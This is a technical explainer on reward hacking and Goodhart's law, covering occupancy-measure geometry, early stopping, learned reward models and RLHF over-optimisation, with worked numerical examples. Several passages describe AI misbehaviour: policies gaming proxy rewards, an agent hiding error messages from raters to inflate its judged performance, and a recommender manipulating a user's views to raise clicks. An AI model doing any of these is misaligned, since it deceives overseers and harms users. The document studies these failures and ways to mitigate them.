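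Now let the proxy reward be 1.8 for staying in B and 3 for moving in B. The angle between the original lists of rewards is 42°, but the angle between their projections is 78°. The projections, in the usual order, are (−0.46, −0.08, 1.16, −0.62) for the true reward and (−0.66, 0.42, 0.06, 0.18) for the proxy. The proxy returns of P, Q and T are 0, 0.9 and 1, so the proxy wrongly ranks T above Q. In the worst case, an agent that went from Q to the mixture 0.1 P + 0.9 T would keep its proxy return of 0.9 while its true return fell from 1 to 0.18, a regret of 82%.

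### The turn at the boundary

Steepest ascent changes the occupancy measure in whichever feasible direction raises the proxy return fastest. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly such a path. Inside the polytope, the path runs straight along the projected proxy. If the projected angle is below 90°, this also raises the true return. When the path reaches the boundary, some occupancy has fallen to zero and can't fall further, so the path turns and continues along the boundary in a direction that may lower the true return.

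In the example, training starts from the uniform policy and mainly reduces the time the agent spends staying in A. Once the agent always leaves A, the path has reached the edge between Q and T, and the agent moves in B with a probability of 0.59. It can then raise the proxy return further only by moving more often in B, which takes the path to T.

| Point on the path | A stay | A move | B stay | B move | Proxy return | True return |
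|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform policy | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.600 | 0.325 |
| Edge between Q and T | 0 | 0.614 | 0.159 | 0.227 | 0.968 | 0.455 |
| T | 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.200 |

The first stretch brings 92% of the total gain in proxy return and raises the true return by 0.13. The remaining 8% lowers the true return by 0.255, leaving it lower than when the agent acted at random. Someone who monitored only the proxy return would see it rise throughout, but more slowly towards the end.

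The true return doesn't have to fall at the boundary. If the true reward were 1 for moving in B and 0 for everything else, the true return would rise from 0.125 to 0.227 on the first stretch and to 0.333 on the second. A fall is possible only if the angle between the true reward and the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the boundary. The latter angle is 11.5° for the edge between Q and T, so the true return can't fall there if the true reward is within 11.5° of the proxy.

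In larger environments, the path hits the boundary many times. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases along the path. If a later stretch were steeper than an earlier one, a straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would also be steeper than the earlier stretch. Because the polytope is convex, this line would lie inside it, so steepest ascent would have taken it. Later stretches therefore tend to point further away from the proxy, so true return becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

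### How often the true return falls

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common this is in four kinds of environment: a grid with up to 14 by 14 cells; a grid with a cliff, where an agent next to the edge may slip; an environment with random transitions between up to 512 states; and a tree whose branches lead either to an end or back to the root. They drew pairs of random rewards and moved from one to the other in steps, which gave ten proxies per pair at different distances from the true reward.

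For each proxy, they computed policies at 27 levels of optimisation pressure, from nearly random to nearly optimal. They set the pressure with either an entropy bonus or Boltzmann-rational policies, and the choice made little difference. They measured harm as the drop from the highest true return at any level to the true return at the highest pressure.

The true return dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This counts drops of any size, and small drops were much more common than large ones. The figure also depends on how the proxies were chosen, since random rewards may not resemble the mistakes designers make. Alexander Pan and colleagues (2022) wrote plausible proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

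Further experiments with random transitions partly supported the geometric account. Proxies at a larger angle from the true reward caused larger and earlier drops. But the angle explained only about 8% of the variation in drop size, presumably because the shape of the polytope near the path matters too. Drops were slightly larger for agents with a higher discount factor. The number of states had no detectable effect, so there is no sign that the problem disappears in larger environments.

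### Stopping before the turn

If a designer knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, it is possible to stop before any harm occurs. Suppose the path currently runs at an angle α to the projected proxy. The true reward can then be at an angle of up to α + θ to the path. As long as this sum is at most 90°, the true return can't fall. The designer doesn't know the true reward but can observe α, because the gain in proxy return per unit of distance is cos α times the length of the projected proxy. The rule is to stop as soon as the next step, from π to π′, would satisfy

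(J₁(π′) − J₁(π)) / ‖d′ − d‖ < sin θ · ‖r₁‖

where J₁ is the proxy return, d and d′ are the two occupancy measures and r₁ is the projected proxy. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, when the inequality holds, some reward within the angle θ has a lower return at π′ than at π. If the gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, the rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case true return.

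In the example, r₁ has length 0.805, so θ = 78° gives a threshold of 0.788. Inside the triangle, the path gains 0.805 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold, so training continues. Along the edge it would gain only 0.160, so training stops there, with a true return of 0.455. Any θ between 11.5° and 90° gives the same stopping point.

The rule prevented a drop in every case in the experiments, but stopping early also missed a lot of true return. The table shows how much was missed with the entropy bonus.

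| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Grid with rewards at the ends | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

The losses occur because the rule protects against every reward within the angle θ, and the return under most of these would have kept rising. A reward of 1 for moving in B is 66° from the proxy, so the rule has to allow for it too. If it is the true reward, stopping at the edge gives up about a third of the available return. A line fitted to the results suggests that, when the true return would have dropped, stopping early helps on average only if the drop exceeds about a fifth of the range of possible returns. The rule therefore best suits cases where avoiding a decline matters more than performing well.

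Stopping early also doesn't lead to a good policy by itself. Q has a true return of 1, more than twice the return at the edge. In an appendix, Karwowski and colleagues propose an algorithm that requests a better estimate of the true reward whenever the rule would stop training, then continues with the new estimate. They prove that it reaches the best policy if the estimates keep improving. At the edge in the example, the designer would only need to find out whether Q or T is better.

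### Where the bound comes from

The guarantee holds only if the bound on the angle is correct. A designer who believed the proxy was within 10° of the true reward would let training continue to T. In a discussion of Karwowski and colleagues' paper on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth objected that typical cases of Goodhart's law don't involve proxies that are approximately right. If a proxy is within a small error of the true utility everywhere, optimising it loses at most twice that error in true utility. Real failures happen when behaviour moves to a region where the proxy is completely wrong. For example, when the British offered a reward for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes.

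One of the paper's authors largely agreed, and attributed the difference to how the paper measures distance. The angle gives every state-action pair the same weight, however rarely the agent visits it. Two rewards can therefore look similar in ordinary behaviour and still be at a large angle. This happens in the two-state example if the designer has observed only agents that follow Q. These agents earn nothing in A under either reward, and in B they earn 2 under the true reward and 1.8 under the proxy, so the rewards look almost proportional. The whole angle of 78° comes from moving in B, which these agents never do. The theorem still holds despite the objection, but a bound estimated from ordinary data may be much too small.

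Another commenter expected the rule to stop too early to be useful. If a game character gets a reward for moving right, early training also makes it more likely to fall into a pit, so the rule would have to allow for the possibility that falling is the goal. A reply pointed out that a bound on the angle excludes goals so strongly opposed to the proxy. The experiments partly support both sides, with almost no loss in the typical random environment but large losses near cliffs.

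### Other training methods and larger environments

The path of steepest ascent through the polytope is an idealisation, because training usually adjusts the parameters of a policy. A commenter in the same discussion thought that reinforcement learning for language models was probably very different from steepest ascent in occupancy. In the two-state example, we can instead apply gradient ascent directly to the probabilities of moving in A and in B. The probability of moving in A reaches 1 first, when the true return is about 0.49. The agent then moves more and more often in B, and the true return falls to 0.2. The true return still rises and then falls, but it peaks at a different point than under steepest ascent in occupancy. This doesn't show that the same happens in a neural network, where one update changes behaviour in many states at once.

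*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* defends this kind of theory because it applies to sequential decision problems in general, whatever the training algorithm. The result on hackability does apply this generally, since it depends only on the set of available policies. Using the early-stopping rule also requires the occupancy measures along the optimisation path and the angle between the rewards. The agenda still lists how the harm depends on the amount of optimisation and on the distance between the rewards as an open question.

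Computing the exact path is infeasible in large environments because they have far too many deterministic policies. Karwowski and colleagues approximated it even in their small environments, using the policies they had computed at different optimisation pressures. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* offers a way to scale up a related worst-case approach by training the agent on the worst reward for a discriminator's current estimate of occupancy. The guarantee depends on the estimate's error.

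The account also assumes that the polytope is correct. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies agents that plan with the right reward but the wrong transition probabilities. Returns aren't linear in the transition probabilities, so the paper compares how the two returns change as the policy changes. It proves that if all stochastic policies are available and neither transition model gives every policy the same return, the two models either rank all policies identically or rank some pair in opposite orders. Unlike with rewards, restricting the agent to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee that a safe alternative model exists.

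However, the paper also bounds how large such a reversal can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and for every action the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability of the next state. With γ = 0.9, if one policy's normalised return is more than 0.083 higher than another's under the model, it can't be more than 0.083 lower in reality. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.50, so the same error can do far more harm to an agent that plans further ahead.

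### Explanations that do without the polytope

Goodhart's law also has explanations that don't rely on a boundary. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the true goal and the proxy's error as random quantities and examines what happens when training selects only outcomes with an extremely high proxy score. If extreme errors are rare compared with extreme values of the goal, a high score still indicates a good outcome. As extreme errors become more common, the correlation between the score and the goal falls to zero and then becomes negative, so further selection does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) makes a similar distinction without assuming that the error is independent of the goal. In a finite MDP, returns are bounded, so errors are too, yet the true return in the two-state example still falls. Goodhart's law therefore doesn't require heavy-tailed errors, though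 they may matter more where scores have no practical limit.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes that the main problem for large language models is compression. A proxy reduces many features of an answer to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same reward. In the polytope, they would be different points with equal proxy return, so the proxy wouldn't favour either. The survey argues that training favours the fabricated proof because it takes less computation to produce. Occupancy measures don't record how hard a behaviour is to learn or compute, so the geometry alone can't explain this preference.

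*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about strong optimisation. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But the paper also proves that, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough, a result it calls Goldilocks' Law. In the two-state example, too, limited optimisation of the proxy raises the true return, while full optimisation leaves it below its starting level.

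## Rewards learned from data

Designers who can't write down a good reward often fit one to human judgements. The fitted reward is also a proxy, but its errors depend on which behaviour people were asked to judge. That behaviour comes from some policy, so the data have their own occupancy measure, and the learned reward is accurate only on average over that measure.

### From comparisons to a reward

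The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the process for language models. Developers first train a model to imitate example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from this model, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model, usually a neural network, on the choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

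To get from choices to rewards, developers need a model of how people choose. The usual one, which Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, presents for pieces of behaviour of any length, gives the probability that a person prefers h to h′ as

σ(r(h) − r(h′)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

where r(h) is the sum of the rewards along h. A difference of 1 means that people choose the better option 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Training looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. If people give ratings instead of comparisons, the model can fit the scores directly.

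Either way, a mistake about behaviour that rarely appears in the data costs almost nothing in training.

### The coverage bound

Let D(s, a) be the share of the data at each state-action pair, and let δ(s, a) be the learned reward minus the true one. For a policy with occupancy measure d, the error in the estimated return is

Σ d(s, a) δ(s, a) = Σ D(s, a) · [d(s, a)/D(s, a)] · δ(s, a)

The right side is an average over the data of a product of two factors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such an average is at most the root-mean-square of one factor times the root-mean-square of the other. For δ, this is the training error E. For the ratio d/D, the mean square is Σ d²/D, which equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence χ² = Σ (d − D)²/D. The result is

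|estimated return − true return| ≤ E · √(1 + χ²)

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound of this kind and describes the coverage term as an amplification factor. If the policy visits a pair that never occurs in the data, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

Suppose the true reward in the two-state example is 1 for staying in B. People label the behaviour of a policy that leaves A about a third of the time and leaves B about once in every 250 steps it spends there, so D = (0.5, 0.2505, 0.2485, 0.001). The learned reward is correct except for moving in B, where it is 3 instead of 0. The training error is √(0.001 · 3²), or about 0.095.

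| Policy | 1 + χ² | Bound on error | Actual error | True return | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data policy | 1 | 0.095 | 0.003 | 0.249 | 0.252 |
| P | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| T | 112.9 | 1.01 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward chooses T and receives no true reward. The bound is almost exact for T because the error is on the pair where T's occupancy most exceeds the data's. Optimisation tends to favour policies affected by errors of this kind, since it increases the occupancy of pairs whose reward is overestimated.

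The true return lost by optimising the learned reward is at most the error for the truly best policy plus the error for the policy the agent learns. The data therefore have to cover both policies, though nobody knows either one when labelling starts. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) derives a similar bound and uses it to decide which outputs people should label, spreading the labels over policies that could become optimal under a class of plausible rewards. If a tenth of the labels in the example concerned moving in B, the same mistake would raise the training error to 0.95 and be easy to notice.

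### When low error still means high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues call this failure error-regret mismatch. The reward model has a low average error on its data, but optimising it produces a policy with high regret relative to the best policy. They call a data distribution safe, for a tolerated error ε and a regret limit L, if no reward model with an average absolute error of at most ε can lead to a regret of L or more. They measure the error relative to the range of the true reward.

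By one theorem, if every state-action pair has positive probability in the data, a small enough ε makes the distribution safe. But the tolerated error shrinks with the probability of the rarest pair, which can be very small in a large environment.

The other results identify which data distributions are unsafe for a fixed ε. A distribution is unsafe if some bad policy, meaning one with a regret of at least L, visits only state-action pairs that together make up less than ε of the data. Raising the reward of these pairs to the maximum makes the bad policy optimal and adds less than ε to the average error. If there are more than 1/ε bad policies and no two visit the same pair, at least one policy's pairs must make up less than ε of the data, so no distribution is safe.

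Without regularisation, a finite list of linear inequalities describes the safe distributions exactly. In the example, the smallest average error that can make T optimal is 1.5 · 0.001 = 0.0015, which comes from overrating moving in B by 1.5. Making P optimal requires an average error of about 0.25. The data thus protect well against P, but against T only if the reward model's average error is below 0.0015.

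Training can include a penalty for moving away from the base policy, the trusted policy that training starts from. With this penalty, the optimised policy can't be much worse than the base policy if the training error is small enough. However, Fluri and colleagues show that for a given training error, mismatch can persist, especially if the base policy gives some bad answers a very low probability.

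A calculation with a single prompt shows why. The usual penalty is λ times the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ) and rescales. With λ = 1, suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 0.001 and all other answers are equally good. Overrating the harmful answer by 9.1 makes the policy choose it 90% of the time, but adds only 0.009 to the average error. If its probability is one in a million, it must be overrated by 16 to have the same effect, but this adds only 0.000016 to the average error. A smaller training error is therefore enough to promote a rarer answer. A KL penalty grows with the logarithm of d/D, while the coverage bound depends on the ratio itself. This is one argument for a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence instead.

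### Measured over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares how accurately reward models judge stories with how well they train another model to write them. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter language model on votes for Reddit stories and used it in place of human judges. It labelled about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories, which they used to train smaller judges. Each smaller judge then compared stories that a policy wrote during the policy's training, while the 32-billion-parameter model rated the policy's progress on an Elo scale, which is based on wins in pairwise comparisons.

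A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict was used to train a policy of the same size. The policy's rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. Training had raised the judge's accuracy on human-written stories from about 60% to more than 80%, yet an untrained version of the judge produced a policy that ended at 542.

Judges that reasoned first were more accurate at every size than judges that answered immediately, but policies trained with them reached a lower peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate test, training with a judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than training with a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate. This fits the coverage bound, since accuracy was averaged over human-written stories, which are distributed differently from the stories the policy writes. But the experiment doesn't isolate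 that cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The ranking may also depend on the reference model. When a different model compared the resulting stories, it chose those from policies trained with immediate-answer judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

A larger dataset allows only slightly more optimisation before performance declines. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the base policy, the gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). They then trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best achievable gain closely followed √log M, so K should grow only as log M. Going from 600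 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%.

One of their optimisation methods was to sample up to 8,192 answers and keep the one with the highest learned reward. With 8,192 samples, the KL divergence from the base policy is only about 8, but 1 + χ² is about 4,100, so the coverage bound multiplies the training error by 64. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses the same chi-squared divergence to measure how well a base policy covers an optimised one.

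### Rewards that change with the policy

One remedy is to collect new labels from the current policy. In the example, labels from T would correct the reward for moving in B but would not cover staying in either state. A reward model trained only on the new labels could therefore make new mistakes. One trained on both rounds of labels could get all four pairs right, and the agent would then choose Q.

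*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of retraining on a 410-million-parameter language model, using a much larger reward model in place of human raters. In the first round, the true score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. In later rounds, it stayed positive at these divergences. Combining the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest. Gains faded after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was the most reliable choice, because policies that had over-optimised early were hard to repair.

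New labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones. They point out that a reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly will fit best on what the starting policy tends to produce, even with unlimited data from that policy. Their method retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those the current policy is more likely to produce. On a summarisation task, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%.

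The reweighting may explain only part of this gain. To limit noise, they raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. They also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy. In a single-run comparison, moving the reference point alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%.

With retraining, the reward depends on the occupancy measure, so return is no longer linear in occupancy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies environments whose rewards and transitions respond to the deployed policy. It defines a stable occupancy measure as one that is optimal for the rewards and transitions it produces, and proves that one exists if the response isn't too abrupt. Once the occupancy measure is stable, retraining gives no reason to change the policy, but the policy's true return may still be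 low.

In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when a policy is drawn from a mixture at the start of an episode, the environment responds to that policy, not to the mixture as a whole. A single policy with the same average occupancy as the mixture could therefore receive different rewards.

Enlarging the state to include the reward model's parameters, or all the labels collected so far, makes the reward a fixed function of state and action again. The state is then enormous, and an agent that optimises over it has an incentive to steer retraining towards reward models that make high reward easy to get.

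### Raters who see only part of the state

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages, while people judge its work from a log. If people usually take a missing message to mean that the agent skipped a step rather than hid a failure, the agent gets a better judgement by suppressing the message than by reporting the failure. RLHF then maximises how good the runs look to someone who sees only the log.

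Lang and colleagues define two failures, both measured against a truly optimal policy. Deceptive inflation makes people overestimate the return more, on average, and makes the policy look better. Overjustification makes people underestimate the return less but lowers the true return, for example by filling the log with details that users don't want. The researchers prove that if the state fully determines what people see, a policy that maximizes only the apparent return must show at least one of these failures relative to a policy that maximizes only the true return.

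Adding the raters' observations so far to the state makes the apparent return linear in occupancy again, because the final judgement depends only on those observations. However, the number of possible observation records can grow exponentially with the length of the run, and adding them restores linearity only for the apparent return. Recovering the true return requires a model of what raters believe about the things they can't see. In four small tests where standard RLHF chose a suboptimal policy, supplying the correct model led to the optimal policy in three. In the fourth, the judgements were compatible with more than one return function, and more data would not resolve the ambiguity.

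### Comparisons of whole trajectories

People often compare whole runs, which gives information about sums of rewards, not the rewards of individual pairs. With unlimited data and raters who see everything, these comparisons are enough to find the best policy. Lang and colleagues cite a proof by Skalse and colleagues that, if people choose according to the formula above, such comparisons determine the return of every possible run up to a constant.

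The assumption of a Markovian reward matters a great deal when data is limited. Under the data policy in the example, the first ten steps of T have a probability of about 4 · 10⁻¹⁵, so no realistic dataset contains them. But one step in a thousand is a move in B, and a reward model that adds up the rewards of individual steps can learn from these moves wherever they occur.

The assumption can also mislead. Van Roy points out that people comparing short clips consider what is likely to happen next. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb a ladder to reach a key, so people prefer clips that end higher up the ladder. A reward model fitted to these choices using only rewards within the clip rewards being at the top. In an experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017), the trained agent stopped there. If the reward could depend on transitions, it could instead express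 the preference as potential shaping, which would be harmless as long as the compared clips start in the same state. Another remedy Van Roy describes is to add the value of the clip's last state to its score and learn values and rewards together.

If people care about the order of events, the designer can include the history in the state. Every reward is then Markovian, but the same move may have different values in different runs. Without some other way to generalise, fitting the model again requires data on almost every run. Van Roy adds that people may keep track of events in their own way, so the learner also has to infer which parts of the history they use.

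### Agents that influence their judges

An agent may also change the people who judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first Bob doesn't want to see them, but if the system shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. If the system stops, he returns to his original views.

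This has the same structure as the two-state example. Bob has his original views in state A and believes in conspiracies in state B. Showing him conspiracy theories corresponds to moving in A and to staying in B. The table gives the rewards from three points of view, with γ = 0.5.

| Whose judgement counts | A stay | A move | B stay | B move | Return of P | Return of Q | Return of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
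| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 | −100 | 10 | 10 | −100 | −63 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 | 100 | −100 | −100 | 100 | 33 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 10 | −100 | 100 | −100 | 10 | 0 | −100 |

The last row corresponds to a recommender system that maximises clicks, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. With γ = 0.5, the best policy under this reward leaves Bob alone. With γ = 0.9, later rewards count for more and outweigh his initial resistance. The return of Q rises to 80 while that of P stays at 10, so the system converts him.

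Here the state already includes Bob's frame of mind, and the occupancy polytope is correct. Enlarging the state solves the technical problem, but someone still has to choose a row of the table, because the mathematics doesn't determine which one. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has decided how to value complete histories, an ordinary MDP with the history in its state can express that decision. They also give a second example with identical numbers, in which a digital personal trainer urges a tired woman to exercise and she is glad once she starts. Many people would accept the influence there and reject it in Bob's case, so no rule based only on the numbers could match both intuitions.

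### When the state is a transcript

For a language model that answers one question, RLHF usually treats the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. When an agent works over many turns, its next action may depend on everything it has read and written, so the natural state is the whole transcript, including tool results. The transcript grows at every step, so no state can occur twice in the same run, and the environment is a tree.

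For a transcript s after t steps and a next action a, the occupancy measure d(s, a) is then (1 − γ)γᵗ times the probability that the agent produces this transcript and follows it with this action. The measure contains the probability of every possible run, so it no longer averages away differences such as those between the three policies that share occupancy M in the discussion of safety constraints. A reward that depends on anything in the transcript, including the order of events, is linear in this occupancy measure.

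Almost no transcript in the data will ever occur again, so counting visits is useless for estimating d/D. Developers can still compute d/D for a given transcript if they know both policies, because the environment's probabilities are the same under both and cancel. This leaves the product, over all turns, of the ratio between the two policies' action probabilities.

Small changes compound in this product. If 1 + χ² is 1.1 for each turn, regardless of the earlier turns, the product is about 117 after 50 turns, and the coverage bound multiplies the training error by about 11. If it is 2 for each turn, the multiplier is more than 30 million. These are worst cases, because the bound allows for unrelated mistakes on every transcript. A real reward model generalises from similar transcripts, which the bound does not take into account, so its errors may be much smaller.

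In practice, researchers can group transcripts by the situations that matter for the score. *Memphis* (2026) does this for a simulated task in which an agent buys lamps on a budget and its score depends on the final history. The errors are in the simulator rather than a reward model, but each still counts in proportion to how often the agent reaches the situation where it occurs. To check coverage, the researchers sorted 2,380 log entries by the businesses they mention and compared them with real-world observations. The result applies only to the agents they tested, since an agent from another model family might rely more on shops whose details the simulator had to invent.

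## Goals that depend on the whole occupancy measure

Each unit of occupancy on a state-action pair adds the same amount to the return, however much time the agent already spends there. Some goals don't work this way. A robot exploring a building should spread its visits evenly, so more time in a room is worth less the longer the robot already spends there. An imitator should stay near a demonstration, so extra time in a state is good only up to the expert's share. A designer who can't choose between several rewards may want to maximize the lowest of their returns.

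These goals are functions F(d) of the occupancy measure, but they aren't weighted sums. In all three, F is concave, which means a mixture of two occupancy measures scores at least as high as the average of their scores. Maximising such a function over the occupancy polytope is called a convex MDP because it is the same as minimising the convex function −F. Barakat and colleagues prefer the broader term "reinforcement learning with general utilities" because many useful goals aren't concave.

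### An optimum inside the triangle

The usual measure of an even spread is the entropy:

H(d) = −Σ d(s, a) log d(s, a)

Entropy would be highest if all four pairs in the two-state example had an occupancy of 1/4. That is impossible, because B gets half the total weight only if the agent goes there at once and never leaves. The highest entropy in the triangle is 1.284, at the occupancy measure (0.277, 0.421, 0.182, 0.120), where the agent moves out of A with probability 0.60 and out of B with probability 0.40. The uniform policy has an entropy of 1.255, and no corner of the triangle has more than 0.69.

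This optimum is the mixture 0.277 P + 0.364 Q + 0.359 T, so its return under any fixed reward is the same weighted average of the returns of P, Q and T. As with M under the safety cap, it can be optimal only if P, Q and T are all optimal too. A fixed reward that makes it optimal therefore gives every policy in the triangle the same return. The same is true when the goal is to match a demonstration by the uniform policy, which also lies inside the triangle.

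A reward can sometimes capture a goal even when the goal's formula is curved. If only the entropy of the states matters and γ is 0.5, the goal ranks policies exactly as a reward of 1 for being in B does. This is because B's share of the discounted time is never above 1/2, and up to that point more time in B always makes the spread more even. With γ = 0.9, B's share can reach 90%. Above 1/2, more time in B makes the spread less even, so the two rankings differ.

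### A game that produces rewards

Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, show that ordinary reinforcement learning can still solve these problems. They use Fenchel duality, which describes a curved function by its tangent planes. The graph of a concave function lies on or below each of its tangent planes, so its height at d is the height of the lowest plane there:

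F(d) = min over r of [ Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) + c(r) ]

The slope r of a plane has one number for each state-action pair, so it can serve as a reward. The offset c(r) is the maximum of F(y) − Σ y(s, a) r(s, a) over y, which is the Fenchel conjugate of −F evaluated at −r. (Zahavy and colleagues minimise a cost, so their signs are reversed.)

Maximising F is now a game in which a policy player chooses d to make the expression in brackets large and a reward player chooses r to make it small. If r is fixed, c(r) is a constant and the policy player faces an ordinary MDP. If d is fixed, the reward player's best choice is the gradient of F at d. For entropy, the gradient is −log d(s, a) − 1, so pairs with low occupancy get a high reward. By the minimax theorem, the value of the game doesn't depend on which player chooses first.

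In one version of the algorithm, the reward player sets the reward to the gradient at the average of all occupancy measures so far. The policy player finds the best policy for that reward, and its occupancy measure joins the average. The table shows four rounds in the two-state example, starting from the uniform policy and leaving out the constant −1.

| Policies in the average | Entropy of the average | Return of P | Return of Q | Return of T | Next policy |
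|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.255 | 0.98 | 1.53 | 1.35 | Q |
| Uniform, Q | 1.212 | 1.67 | 0.99 | 1.48 | P |
| Uniform, Q, P | 1.176 | 0.78 | 1.40 | 1.88 | T |
| Uniform, Q, P, T | 1.273 | 1.07 | 1.40 | 1.36 | Q |

Each new policy's occupancy measure is a corner with low entropy, but the average of these measures approaches the optimum. At the optimum, P, Q and T all have a return of 1.284, so no policy is better than another under the final reward.

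Zahavy and colleagues bound the average's distance from the optimum by the sum of the two players' average regrets. A player's regret is how much worse it did than the best single choice in hindsight. With standard algorithms for both players, the bound falls as 1/√K after K rounds. Their estimates of how much data this takes assume a reward player with a guaranteed regret. In practice, that player must estimate occupancies from samples, which takes more data.

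Several methods from earlier sections are versions of this game. If F is minus half the squared distance to the expert's occupancy measure, the gradient is d_E − d, which gives positive reward to pairs that the learner visits less often than the expert does. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship algorithm is a variant that recomputes the best mixture of all earlier policies in each round. GAIL and constrained MDPs also fit the framework. In constrained MDPs, the oscillating penalty is the reward player's move.

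DIAYN, a method for training a set of distinct skills, maximises the objective that GAIL minimises to make the learner hard to tell apart from the expert. Maximising it makes the skills easy to tell apart. DIAYN's objective isn't concave, so the game gives only upper and lower bounds on the best value.

### Following the gradient in small steps

Solving a full reinforcement learning problem in every round takes a lot of computation. Milosevic and Scherf point out that common actor-critic methods, which improve a policy in small steps, already rely on a linear approximation around the current policy. These methods can therefore use the gradient of F as the reward and recompute it after each step. F has to be differentiable but need not be concave. With neural networks, these methods seek only a local optimum even when the goal is linear, because occupancy is a nonlinear function of the parameters.

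Q-learning doesn't work without changes. It estimates the value of each action assuming that all later actions are optimal for the current reward. In the triangle, this leads to a corner, however accurate the estimates are.

The gradient also depends on an occupancy measure that the agent doesn't know. Barakat and colleagues explain that this measure is harder to learn than the values used in ordinary reinforcement learning, because a state's occupancy depends on all the states that lead to it, while its value depends on the states that follow it, which the agent observes next.

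### In what sense a reward is enough

A lemma from Zahavy and colleagues seems to contradict the title of their paper. The lemma is that, for some environments and concave goals, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies as the goal. The entropy goal on the triangle is an example. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024) stress this lemma in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*.

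The two statements are consistent because the reward in the game isn't fixed. Reward is enough to train the agent if it is repeatedly recomputed from the agent's occupancy measure, but the last reward in the game can't describe the goal by itself, since all policies have the same expected return under it. The designer still has to specify F, and any mistake in F affects every reward in the game.

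Çelikok and colleagues keep the dependence explicit by writing the reward as R(s, a, d). They build on Matthieu Geist and colleagues' proof that such a problem is equivalent to a mean-field game, a model of a very large population in which no individual affects the overall distribution d. Each individual's reward is the gradient of F at d. A policy is optimal for F exactly when nobody in a population that follows it could gain by switching. If everyone in the two-state example follows the entropy-maximising policy, every alternative also earns 1.284, so nobody gains by switching. If everyone follows Q, the pairs that nobody visits have extremely high rewards.

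This matters for inferring rewards from behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a captain can sail to ports worth 10, 5 and 1, but a mistake on the direct route to the best port can lead into waters with a penalty of 100. The ship goes exactly where the captain steers, but the captain is tired and finds it mentally taxing to depart from low-effort habits, so they take a more forgiving route to the port worth 5. Standard inverse reinforcement learning rules out the true reward, even with unlimited data, because only the direct route to the best port is optimal under that reward.

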